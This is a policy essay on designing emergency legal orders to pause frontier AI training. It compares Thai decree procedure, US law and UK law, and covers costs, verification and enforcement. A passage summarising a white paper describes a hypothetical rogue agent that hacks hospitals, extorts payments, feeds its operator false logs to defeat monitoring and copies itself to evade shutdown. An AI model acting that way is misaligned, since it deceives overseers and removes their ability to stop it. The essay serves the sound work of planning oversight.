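President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI ten days before the letter, but the letter was not issued under it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

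Nothing in the order lets an official halt a model's release or training. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new AI models. But it does not forbid one either, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law to require Anthropic to obtain a licence without breaching the order.

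The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers refuse to take part. After June, refusing looked riskier. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, then released it publicly about two weeks later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what he considered optimal. Because there was no order, OpenAI had no decision to challenge in court.

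### The two reviews compared

| | Thai loan decree | US letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated reasons** | The cabinet gave reasons in public and sent the court an explanation | The letter cited legal powers but no facts, and the department did not publish it |
| **Vote by the legislature** | The House approved the decree after about 109 days | None |
| **Deadline for a court** | 60 days, which the court met | None |
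| **Conditions for lifting** | None; the borrowing power ends on 30 September 2027 | None at first; three commitments by Anthropic at the end |
| **Time in force before it ended or a court ruled** | 61 days | 18 days |

The American restrictions lasted a much shorter time but had none of the Thai safeguards. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. No law set a deadline for the judge's ruling, and the department withdrew the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which probably left little of the case to decide.

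Thai safeguards would not have helped Anthropic much either. A court with sixty days to rule from 12 June would have had until 11 August, about six weeks after Fable 5 came back. Negotiation ended the restrictions, and it can be faster than any court.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. He kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would give the government its frontier models to test before release, which the executive order had left voluntary.

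Some of these commitments may be good for safety, but Anthropic made them while its best models were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the risk of another shutdown could threaten the sale. A company that wins in court can resume work without promising anything. If a pause order has no early hearing, the government can ask for concessions that have little to do with the original danger, and the company may agree because each further day is expensive.

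### What a government can undo

A loan decree becomes harder to reverse as the government spends the money, whereas an order to pause stops training that the developer can usually resume from its last checkpoint.

At the earlier price of $2 a chip-hour, pausing the example run for 19 days, as long as Anthropic was offline, would cost about $46 million in idle chips. Pausing it for 61 days, as long as the Thai decree had run before the ruling, would cost about $146 million.

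A developer that rents its chips may be unable to resume training after the pause, even though its checkpoint is safe. Suppose it has rented the chips for 70 days and the pause begins on day 28 of the 58-day run. After 61 days of waiting, it is day 89. The rental ended 19 days ago, and the provider may have promised the chips to somebody else, but the developer still needs them for another 30 days.

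Losing its lead over rivals is probably the largest harm to a paused company and the hardest to measure. If competitors typically take about six months to match a new model, a 61-day pause on one company uses up a third of that time. Pausing every domestic developer would prevent the company from losing its lead to domestic rivals, but not to foreign ones. A later court ruling in the company's favor cannot restore the lead.

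These costs have to be weighed against the harm a justified pause prevents, which may be permanent. On chip costs alone, a $146 million pause is worthwhile if it removes a 15% chance of $1 billion in damage. Counting lost ground would raise the probability needed to justify the pause, and counting a danger to human life would lower it. But if nobody uses the 61 days to test the model or improve its safeguards, the same danger returns when training resumes.

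A judge's first decision, whether to suspend the order during review, is therefore unusually important. In the Thai case, suspending the decree on 18 May would have delayed relief but kept both outcomes possible. With an AI pause, if the judge suspends the order when 30 days of training remain, the run can finish before a 60-day review does. The developer may lose two months if the judge leaves a mistaken order in force. As a compromise, the judge could let training continue only as far as the next scheduled safety test and bar the developer from using or releasing the model. That would suit a danger that arises after training, but not one that exists during the run.

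### Who pays for a wrongful pause

A cabinet has less financial reason to be careful with a pause order than with a loan decree. If the Thai court had struck down the loan decree, the government would have had to sort out its own debts. By the time a court struck down a pause order, most of the loss would already have fallen on the developer and its investors.

The developer could try to pass on some of the cost. Its contract with a data centre might excuse it from paying for chips that the government had forbidden it to use, and the centre's owner would then lose the rent. Customers who had planned around the new model would have to wait for it, and few could claim compensation.

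Recovering money from the government would be difficult. Thailand's constitution does not mention compensation. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies, lets a court set aside an unlawful decision but not award damages for it. The Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, exempts most decisions made under it from even that review. A developer might argue that the government had in effect taken its property, but that claim would be hard to win against a temporary safety restriction.

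A law on pause orders could set compensation in advance, at a fixed amount for each idle chip-hour, payable if a court later voids the order. At $2 per chip-hour, a wrongful 61-day pause of the example run would cost taxpayers the same $146 million, about a seventh of what Thailand borrowed in June alone. Chip-hours are easy to count, while litigation over lost market share could take years. The payment would not cover all of the developer's losses, but the minister would know before signing how much a wrongful pause would cost the government.

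Such a promise might also make a minister hesitate to issue a needed order. The government would reduce that risk if it paid only when the order lacked reasonable grounds on the day it was issued. A developer whose model looked dangerous in May and proved harmless in July would then bear its own losses, as airlines mostly did in 2010 when European authorities closed much of the continent's airspace over volcanic ash.

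## Whether an order can stop a training run

Thailand's Finance Ministry wanted to borrow the 400 billion baht, so nobody had to force it to use the loan decree. A pause order, however, would go to private companies with good reasons to continue training. In the 58-day example run, a developer paying $2 per chip-hour has spent about $100 million by day 42 on a model it cannot yet sell.

To stop a training run, the government has to find it and deliver the order to someone who can carry it out. Officials then have to confirm that the chips have stopped or moved to other work, and keep checking until the pause ends.

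### Finding the run and serving the order

A frontier training run is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. If each of the 50,000 chips in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run needs 70 megawatts. Real sites can be much larger. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) reports that one training campus can draw as much power as a mid-sized city for a single job, and that the job's demand swings by hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

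An electricity meter cannot show an official what the chips are computing, though, and the swings in power demand may become a less reliable clue. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that gas turbines cracked at Colossus, xAI's computing site in Memphis, Tennessee, where batteries help smooth the swings. The batteries protect the turbines but would also blur the pattern an inspector might look for.

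Requiring developers to report their runs is simpler. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, a total the example run would pass on its sixth day. For a pause, the report would also need to give the site, the owner of the chips and the expected finishing date, and it should arrive before training begins.

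If the developer rents its chips, the government should serve the order on the data centre's operator as well. The operator can cut off access to the chips and has much less to gain from the finished model.

The order also has to cover the checkpoint, the saved state from which a training run can resume. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint might take up 14 terabytes, because engineers save several extra numbers for each weight. Someone could send it to another country in about three hours over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A government can forbid its own companies to resume the run abroad, but it has less power over a foreign company that was only renting chips on its territory.

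### Cutting the power

If the developer and the operator both refuse, the obvious last resort is to cut the power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States have a quick, lawful way to do that to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control.

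In the scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments, which it presents as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so monitoring finds nothing wrong. The original developer cannot switch the agent off, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version or the hardware.

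Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate danger. In a threat to civilisation, they reason, officials might simply disregard the legal obstacles.

The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including trouble finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and unsettled questions about who has the legal authority to act. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that power grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. Officials might eventually get a court order, but a rogue AI agent could copy itself elsewhere first. Colgan and colleagues still consider the courts the realistic route when companies will not act voluntarily.

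Backup power is the main physical obstacle to stopping a training run. The white paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. According to Gottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, data centres ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in summer 2025.

Suddenly cutting power to a data centre can also cause trouble for everyone else on the grid. On 22 July 2026, Virginia data centres using 3.8 gigawatts dropped off the grid, the largest such event in the history of the regional grid operator, PJM. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements after 3.8 GW of load* that PJM is now considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. A utility might reasonably resist an order to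 disconnect a huge customer within minutes.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This is slightly unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain a means of shutdown, though it still relies on them to use it. The criticism applies fully to Thailand's section 172, which deals with who makes a decree and who approves it. A decree's drafters could fill the gap because a decree has the force of an Act, so it can specify when a utility must disconnect a site and protect the utility from lawsuits for doing so.

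### Why a training run is easier to stop

The white paper is about models in use. It notes that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one. A training run at a known site also has an owner, whom the government can fine or prosecute.

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order, ending with cutting the power, which is the least precise. The right-hand column of the table applies each response to a training run instead.

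| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail against an escaped agent | Training run at a known site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Detection and monitoring** | Developer or deployer | The agent conceals what it is doing | The developer knows about the run, but the government may not |
| **2. Voluntary network disconnection** | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds passwords and accounts nobody knows about | Of little use, since chips in one building can train without the internet |
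| **3. Model shutdown** | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines | Engineers save a checkpoint and stop the job |
| **4. Facility shutdown** | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | The same order can bind the operator |
| **5. Compelled network disconnection** | Many private network companies | One missed connection is enough | Could break up a run spread over several sites |
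| **6. Grid disconnection** | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power, or computing power abroad | Diesel may last for days, but a gas plant on site could last for the whole run |

The delay in the courts matters less for a training run than for an escaped agent. If a judge took three days to order a disconnection, the developer could complete about 5% more of a 58-day run, but an escaped agent might use that time to disappear.

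On-site power matters more, because a growing number of sites do not depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes dozens of temporary gas turbines powering the expansion of Colossus. Disconnecting such a site from the grid would not stop it. The government would have to cut off its fuel, which would probably require a separate order to a different company under a different law.

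Most frontier developers would obey a lawful order to stop a training run, because openly defying it would put their well-known executives, large offices and shareholders at risk. Secret defiance is more likely than open defiance.

### Checking that training has stopped

A complete shutdown is the easiest pause to check, because inspectors can watch the site's power use fall and walk through a quiet building. But it idles chips that could be running existing models for customers. Letting the company use them that way makes the pause cheaper but much harder to check, because the chips stay busy and power use barely falls.

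Much of the work on this problem comes from MIRI, the institute that wants the Halt. Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) mainly for governments that do not trust each other, but they note that many of the methods would also work on companies. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. New chips could also report their own location, for example by measuring how long signals take to travel to servers around the world, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

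Inspectors may know where the chips are without knowing what the chips are being used for. One solution is to have the company register every computing job. Inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs to check the register, and the company then has to show that the chip-hours not used by registered jobs are too few for a prohibited run.

The less training a company has left when a pause begins, the less chip time it needs to finish the run secretly. Over 90 days, 50,000 chips provide 108 million chip-hours. A company with 30 days of training left would need 36 million of them, or a third, which would be difficult to hide. A company with one day left would need only 1.2 million, or about 1%. A pause that starts late in a run therefore needs much stricter tracking of chip use, or some way to lock up the checkpoint, though the company might have kept a secret copy.

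Another method is to limit how fast data can pass between groups of chips. During training, chips exchange adjustments to the model's weights. With a trillion weights and two bytes for each adjustment, one full exchange is two terabytes. If inspectors limited a group of 128 chips to one megabyte a second, the group could still send out a great deal of text, because text takes up so little data, but a single exchange would take about 23 days. Engineers can compress the adjustments, but a run needs many thousands of exchanges. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the company's code.

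Most of the verification methods reviewed needed years of development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still lists checks on chip use among the methods that require significant research. A government that wanted to pause training next month would have to rely mostly on people to verify compliance.

Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors American nuclear plants have had since 1978. He also wants governments to reward whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does by paying them 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Under the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $10 million a day, a company that trained secretly for 20 days could owe $200 million. A similar reward scheme would pay the employee who reported it $20 million to $60 million. Because a large run needs many engineers, few executives would want to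 rely on all of them staying silent.

### Ways around a pause

A company could spread its run over several smaller sites. Ten sites with 5,000 chips each would have as many chips as the example run, and Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about that size could carry out a large run together. Training over long distances is usually less efficient, but a company with no legal alternative might accept the delay. Inspectors would have to watch both well-known data centres and fairly small ones.

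A company could also continue training under another name. In the later stages of training, much of the computing time can go to the model's attempts at tasks, which look a lot like ordinary use, so the company could claim to be serving customers. Or it could split a run of 10²⁶ operations into five runs of 2 × 10²⁵, each starting from the checkpoint the previous run produced. A pause order should therefore count all the computation that has gone into a model, whatever the company calls each part.

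Research is harder to control than either of these. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed less computing power than eight H100s, a common AI chip, can provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Suppose a long pause begins on day 28 of the example run, and during it researchers find ways to halve the computing power needed to train a model. Once the pause ends, the company could throw away its checkpoint, start again and finish in 29 days, a day sooner than if it resumed the old run with the old method.

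Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at large scale, so researchers eventually need the big clusters that inspectors can watch. Scher proposes reviewing the training code on those clusters for unfamiliar methods, but warns that governments could misuse some of the checks to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Policing research is probably not worth the intrusion for a three-month pause, but a moratorium of several years would almost certainly require it.

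### One country or several

Companies in the United States and China do most frontier training. China's best models are some months behind the best American ones, and Chinese developers have much less computing power, partly because US export controls restrict which chips they can buy. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expected the next closest developer to take a couple of years to catch up if both countries paused.

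Whether six months is enough depends on what the government fears. If it fears one model that has behaved alarmingly in tests, that model's home country can deal with it alone, because nobody else can finish the model without a copy of its weights. But if any model of that size could be dangerous, a pause by one country helps only until someone trains one elsewhere.

A Chinese company that caught up six months into an American pause would be roughly where the Americans stopped, and would need more time and more chips to pull ahead. But a pause of a year or more would probably give China the lead.

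The joint agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the example run, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It also bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary businesses. The limits are so low partly to account for improvements in training methods over the decades the agreement might last.

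A short joint pause could be much simpler. Each side could shut down its largest known training sites and admit the other's inspectors. Neither could build a big secret data centre in 90 days, although either might already have one. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of verifying a long halt, and they would be a smaller problem in a short one.

### China's emergency planning

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 mentions AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for providers of generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also set out four phases of work for providers: preparing for incidents,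 watching for early signs, responding and recovering.

These plans mostly suit services already in use. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules chiefly target harmful content and security problems, while preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, comes closer to a training pause, since crossing one of its "red lines" can lead to restrictions on further development.

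The Chinese government has stronger means of enforcement than its plans suggest. Providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so officials can hold back a new model without declaring an emergency. State-owned companies run the electricity grid and the main telecoms networks. Officials who wanted to disconnect a data centre would probably not face the legal delays that Colgan and colleagues expect in the United States. A Chinese developer would have little hope of resisting in public.

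The Chinese government could easily impose a pause, but outsiders would find it hard to believe that the pause was holding. The government could close a data centre with a telephone call and later reopen it the same way, and Chinese employees would take an enormous risk if they reported a secret project to foreigners. Inspectors would therefore matter even more in China than in the United States.

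### What Thailand could stop

Thailand could stop very little frontier training. It has commercial data centres, and Thai developers have adapted existing models to the Thai language, but no frontier company has announced that it trains its largest models there. If one of the ten sites in a distributed run were in Thailand and had 5,000 chips, closing it on the first day would lengthen the run from 58 days to about 64.

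The Thai government would find a domestic power cut easier to arrange than American officials would, because state enterprises run the transmission grid and distribute most of the country's electricity. In February 2025, Thailand stopped supplying power to five areas just across the border in Myanmar to disrupt online scam centres, but some of the centres switched to generators.

A Thai order would be most useful as part of a joint pause, to prevent a company from moving its checkpoint to Thailand and continuing the training run there. The cabinet could ban this by emergency decree within days, well before much training had moved.

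## A Thai-style pause order worked through day by day

In this invented example, a country with a frontier AI developer has copied sections 172 and 173 of Thailand's constitution, and like Thailand it has 500 MPs and 200 senators. The developer is on day 28 of the 58-day training run from the earlier examples. An outside evaluator gives the latest checkpoint 100 hacking tasks, and the model completes 70 of them without human help. The developer's previous model completed 15.

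The cabinet fears that criminals could use the finished model to hack hospitals and banks. It issues a decree pausing every training run that would exceed 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The decree has no end date. Some MPs think the cabinet has overreacted.

### A direct copy of section 172

These days count from the order, not from the start of training.

- **Day 0.** The decree takes effect. The developer saves a checkpoint and stops, with 30 days of training left. The same afternoon, 100 MPs petition against the decree, which postpones parliament's vote.
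- **Day 3.** The speaker refers the petition to the constitutional court, on the last permitted day.
- **Day 30.** Without the pause, the training run would have finished.
- **Day 63.** The court rules, again on the last permitted day. Parliament may now vote.
- **Day 70.** MPs vote on the decree.

The pause runs for nine weeks before anyone outside the executive rules on it. The vote could also come much later, because section 172 sets no deadline in days. If MPs took as long after the ruling as the Thai House did with the 2026 loan decree, they would vote on day 111.

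The petitioners doubt the evidence but can challenge only the decree's purpose. The judges would therefore spend two months deciding whether protecting hospitals from cyberattacks is a matter of public safety, and their ruling probably wouldn't help the petitioners.

A 63-day pause is long for the AI industry. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The pause would last about 41% of the five months between the first and third releases, and nearly as long as the 69 days between the second and third.

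In those 69 days, Anthropic's score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, rose from 17.9% with Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with Fable 5.2, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers work on several models at once, so a nine-week pause would not necessarily set a company back by exactly one release. But the model could already be a generation behind its competitors by the time parliament voted on it.

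OpenAI has already paused training over safety without a government order, stopping some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It had also rated Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its safety policy committed it to pausing development. Astra's delay may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

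OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Even then, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its attempts at tasks, "remains on hold", according to a company post quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. This is one company's account of its own pause, but it gives a rough idea of how long a first order might need to last, since some repairs took two weeks and others are taking longer.

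### The same pause with a 30-day limit

Now suppose the law has one more rule, under which the order expires after 30 days unless both chambers approve it.

On its own, this change would backfire, because any 100 MPs or 40 senators could end a pause just by filing a petition, however good the evidence for the pause was. The petition would still postpone the vote until day 63, but the order would now expire on day 30, before parliament is allowed to approve it. To prevent this, the drafters would also have to delete the rule that makes parliament wait for the court.

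With both changes, the calendar might look like this:

- **Day 0.** The order takes effect, and 100 MPs petition against it.
- **Day 3.** The speaker refers the petition to the court.
- **Day 14.** The evaluator tests the saved checkpoint again and sends the results to both chambers.
- **Day 21.** MPs vote, and if they approve the order, senators vote the following week.
- **Day 30.** The order ends unless both chambers have approved it.
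- **Day 63.** The court reaches its deadline. If the order has already ended, the ruling still decides whether any fines were lawful.

Parliament now votes six weeks before the court's deadline, with a second set of test results available. Approval also needs a time limit, such as another 90 days, or the pause would become permanent.

Thirty days is a compromise. It is about twice as long as OpenAI's break, leaving time for a second round of tests and a debate. A ten-day limit would burden the developer less, but legislators might have to vote before anyone had checked the first result.

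### The cost of a mistaken pause and of a justified one

Suppose first that the pause was a mistake. The evaluator had accidentally left a list of passwords in the test network, and the model used them. Without the list, it completes only 18 of the 100 tasks.

Under the direct copy of section 172, the cabinet could admit the error and withdraw the decree. If it was too embarrassed, the court would probably still uphold the decree because its purpose was public safety. The pause would last at least 63 days. At the earlier figure of $2.4 million a day, the idle chips would cost about $151 million. The 30-day limit would cap this at $72 million, and the developer would finish training on day 60 instead of day 93 or later.

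Those figures don't include the ground the developer loses to its rivals. Axios reported that after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 while Astra was still waiting, the investor Gavin Baker called the timing "quite a flex". A company would find losing ground this way especially hard to accept if somebody else's faulty test had caused its delay.

Now suppose the first result was right and the model is dangerous. Both versions stop the run on the same day, and each day of the pause costs the developer the same amount. The one serious disadvantage of the 30-day version is that parliament may fail to vote in time, perhaps because it is in recess or the two chambers disagree. The developer could then resume on day 30 and finish on day 60 without having fixed anything.

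Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose pauses are as likely to be mistaken as justified, and letting a justified one expire causes $1 billion of damage on average. The shorter limit saves 33 days of idle chips, or about $79 million, whenever the pause is mistaken. It loses $1 billion whenever the pause is justified and parliament misses the deadline. The two balance if parliament misses the deadline in about 8% of justified cases:

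0.5 × $79 million = 0.5 × 0.079 × $1 billion

If parliament is less reliable than that, the direct copy does less damage. But if four pauses in five are mistaken, the 30-day version does less damage as long as parliament misses no more than about 32% of the deadlines. All these inputs are invented, and they leave out lost ground and danger to human life.

The 30-day limit still seems the better design, because it is much easier to make a legislature more reliable than to make a cabinet admit that it stopped an industry over a list of passwords. A country can require an absent parliament to return and guarantee a vote in each chamber before the deadline.

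### Why an American president could not issue the decree

President Harry Truman tried something close to the Thai sequence in April 1952, during the Korean War. Steelworkers were about to strike, and he believed a strike would leave the army short of weapons. A few hours before it was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. He reported this to Congress the next morning and later wrote that Congress could reject his decision, but Congress took no action.

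In Thailand, an order like Truman's could have been valid law until parliament voted on it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's order must be authorized by an Act of Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman's was authorized by neither. He added that a president's duty to carry out the laws "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker".

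Black pointed out that Truman's order was built like a statute. It gave reasons for a policy, turned the policy into binding rules, and authorised an official to make more of them. A Thai emergency decree does much the same. A president who paused AI training by such an order, without a law from Congress, would probably lose in court too.

The ruling leaves a little room for argument. Two of the six justices in the majority, Harold Burton and Tom Clark, relied on Congress having already provided other procedures for labour disputes, including a 60-day cooling-off period under a court order. Burton left open the question of an imminent attack. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, objected that the majority's approach would leave a president powerless when action was most needed. A president facing an AI-run attack on the electricity grid might persuade a court that the situation was different,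 but a worrying test result from an unfinished model would be a much weaker case.

Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the majority, described a safer method in which Congress grants emergency powers in advance and leaves them dormant until the executive needs them. The attorney general had counted 99 such grants in 1939. The FRONTIER Act would work this way, so the Secretary of Commerce would be using a power that Congress had already granted.

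The case also shows roughly how fast American courts can move. A district judge ruled against the seizure after 22 days, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. The Supreme Court decided the case 55 days after Truman's order, which was quick for a constitutional case but only eight days faster than the court in the invented example.

### Why the order should expire by itself

An American law could not copy the Thai rule that a decree ends when the House rejects it. Congress once put similar provisions in many laws, and the House used one to overturn a decision letting Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. In his case, INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that such provisions are unconstitutional.

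Chadha had come to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge allowed him to remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either chamber of Congress cancel such a decision. In December 1975 the House cancelled the decisions for Chadha and five other people without debate, a recorded vote or printed copies of the resolution for its members.

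In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the House could not overturn an executive branch decision on its own. The House had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, which counts as making law. Both chambers must pass a law in the same form and send it to the president, who can veto it. A clause letting the House alone end an AI pause would fail for the same reason, as would one letting both chambers end it without involving the president.

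An order that expires avoids this problem because nobody has to cancel it. Congress sets the 30-day limit in the original statute, which both chambers pass and the president signs. The order ends on day 30 under that statute, and continuing it takes a new law. The Supreme Court noted in *Chadha* that "durational limits on authorizations" are well within Congress's power. James Madison predicted in 1787 that lawmakers would put time limits on doubtful laws, so that those laws would need renewal instead of repeal.

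The expiry date also changes who needs the votes. If the order had no expiry date, Congress could end it against the president's wishes only by overriding a veto, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Because the order expires, the president needs a majority in each chamber to keep the pause going. But ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could let a justified pause expire by blocking a vote on its renewal. The statute should limit debate on a bill to continue the order, as Congress has done for some other kinds of bill.

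One-fifth of a chamber would be 87 representatives or 20 senators. They could not take a Thai-style petition to the Supreme Court, because federal courts normally decide disputes only for people who have suffered an injury. Chadha could sue because he faced deportation, and a paused developer could sue for a similar reason, but 20 senators who merely disagreed with the order probably could not. They would be more useful inside Congress, where each chamber controls its own procedure. The statute could let one-fifth of either chamber force a vote on continuing the pause if its leaders tried to avoid one.

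### A parliamentary version

A parliamentary country could keep more of the Thai design, and Britain already has a stricter version of it in Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Ministers can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act could do, including banning specified activities, if a serious emergency has begun or is about to begin and the need is urgent. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if both Houses don't approve them within seven days of ministers presenting them to Parliament. Both Houses together can also amend or cancel them. If Parliament is away, it must return within five days, so a pause order made during a recess would normally need approval by about day 10. The Act would suit an AI pause badly in two respects, because the longest prison sentence for disobedience is three months and ministers can make new regulations when the old ones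 lapse. MPs considered an amendment to end any such series after 90 days, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004), but the Act has no such cap. The government describes the powers as "a last resort" in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*. Britain may therefore already have much of the last-resort power that ministers declined to create for AI in September 2026, at least for training in Britain.

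### Clause by clause

The table shows how an American pause law could handle each part of sections 172 and 173, in order. Such a law would also need provisions missing from the Thai sections, such as a cap on repeated orders, a way to enforce orders, and a way to get evidence from developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, is a useful model for gathering evidence. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security demand documents and testimony, and would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it.

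| Thai clause | Copy or change? | American version |
|---|---|---|
| **Section 172, paragraph 1:** safety, economic security or public calamity | Change | Keep public safety, and add a measured capability as the normal trigger |
| **Paragraph 1:** the decree has the force of an Act | No counterpart | Congress passes a statute first, and the Secretary of Commerce issues orders under it |
| **Paragraph 2:** the cabinet considers the need urgent | Change | The Secretary gives written reasons and evidence that a court can check |
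| **Paragraph 3:** the cabinet submits the decree without delay and calls parliament back if necessary | Copy, with a deadline | Congress receives the order within three days, and the president recalls it if it is away |
| **Paragraph 3:** the decree lapses if parliament rejects it | Change | The order ends after 30 days unless a new statute continues it |
| **Paragraph 3:** earlier acts remain valid | Copy | A lawful fine for training on day 10 survives the order's expiry |
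| **Paragraph 4:** older laws come back into force | No counterpart | An order made under a statute does not repeal other statutes |
| **Paragraph 5:** an approved decree continues as an Act | Change | The statute that continues the pause has its own end date |
| **Paragraph 5:** the House can override the Senate | No counterpart | Both chambers must pass the same bill |
| **Paragraph 6:** the prime minister publishes the result | Copy, with one exception | The government publishes the result, but the order expires on time even if it does not |
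| **Paragraph 7:** each chamber acts at the first opportunity | Change | Each chamber must vote by day 25 |
| **Section 173:** one-fifth of a chamber can petition the court | No counterpart | The developer sues, and one-fifth of a chamber can force a vote in Congress |
| **Section 173:** parliament waits for the court | Change | Congress can vote while the case continues |
| **Section 173:** the court rules within 60 days | Change | A judge decides within 14 days whether to suspend the order, and gives a full ruling later |
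| **Section 173:** a decree that fails in court is void from the start | Copy | The government refunds any fines if a court finds the order unlawful |
| **Section 173:** two-thirds of the judges must agree | No counterpart | A simple majority of the judges hearing the case is enough |
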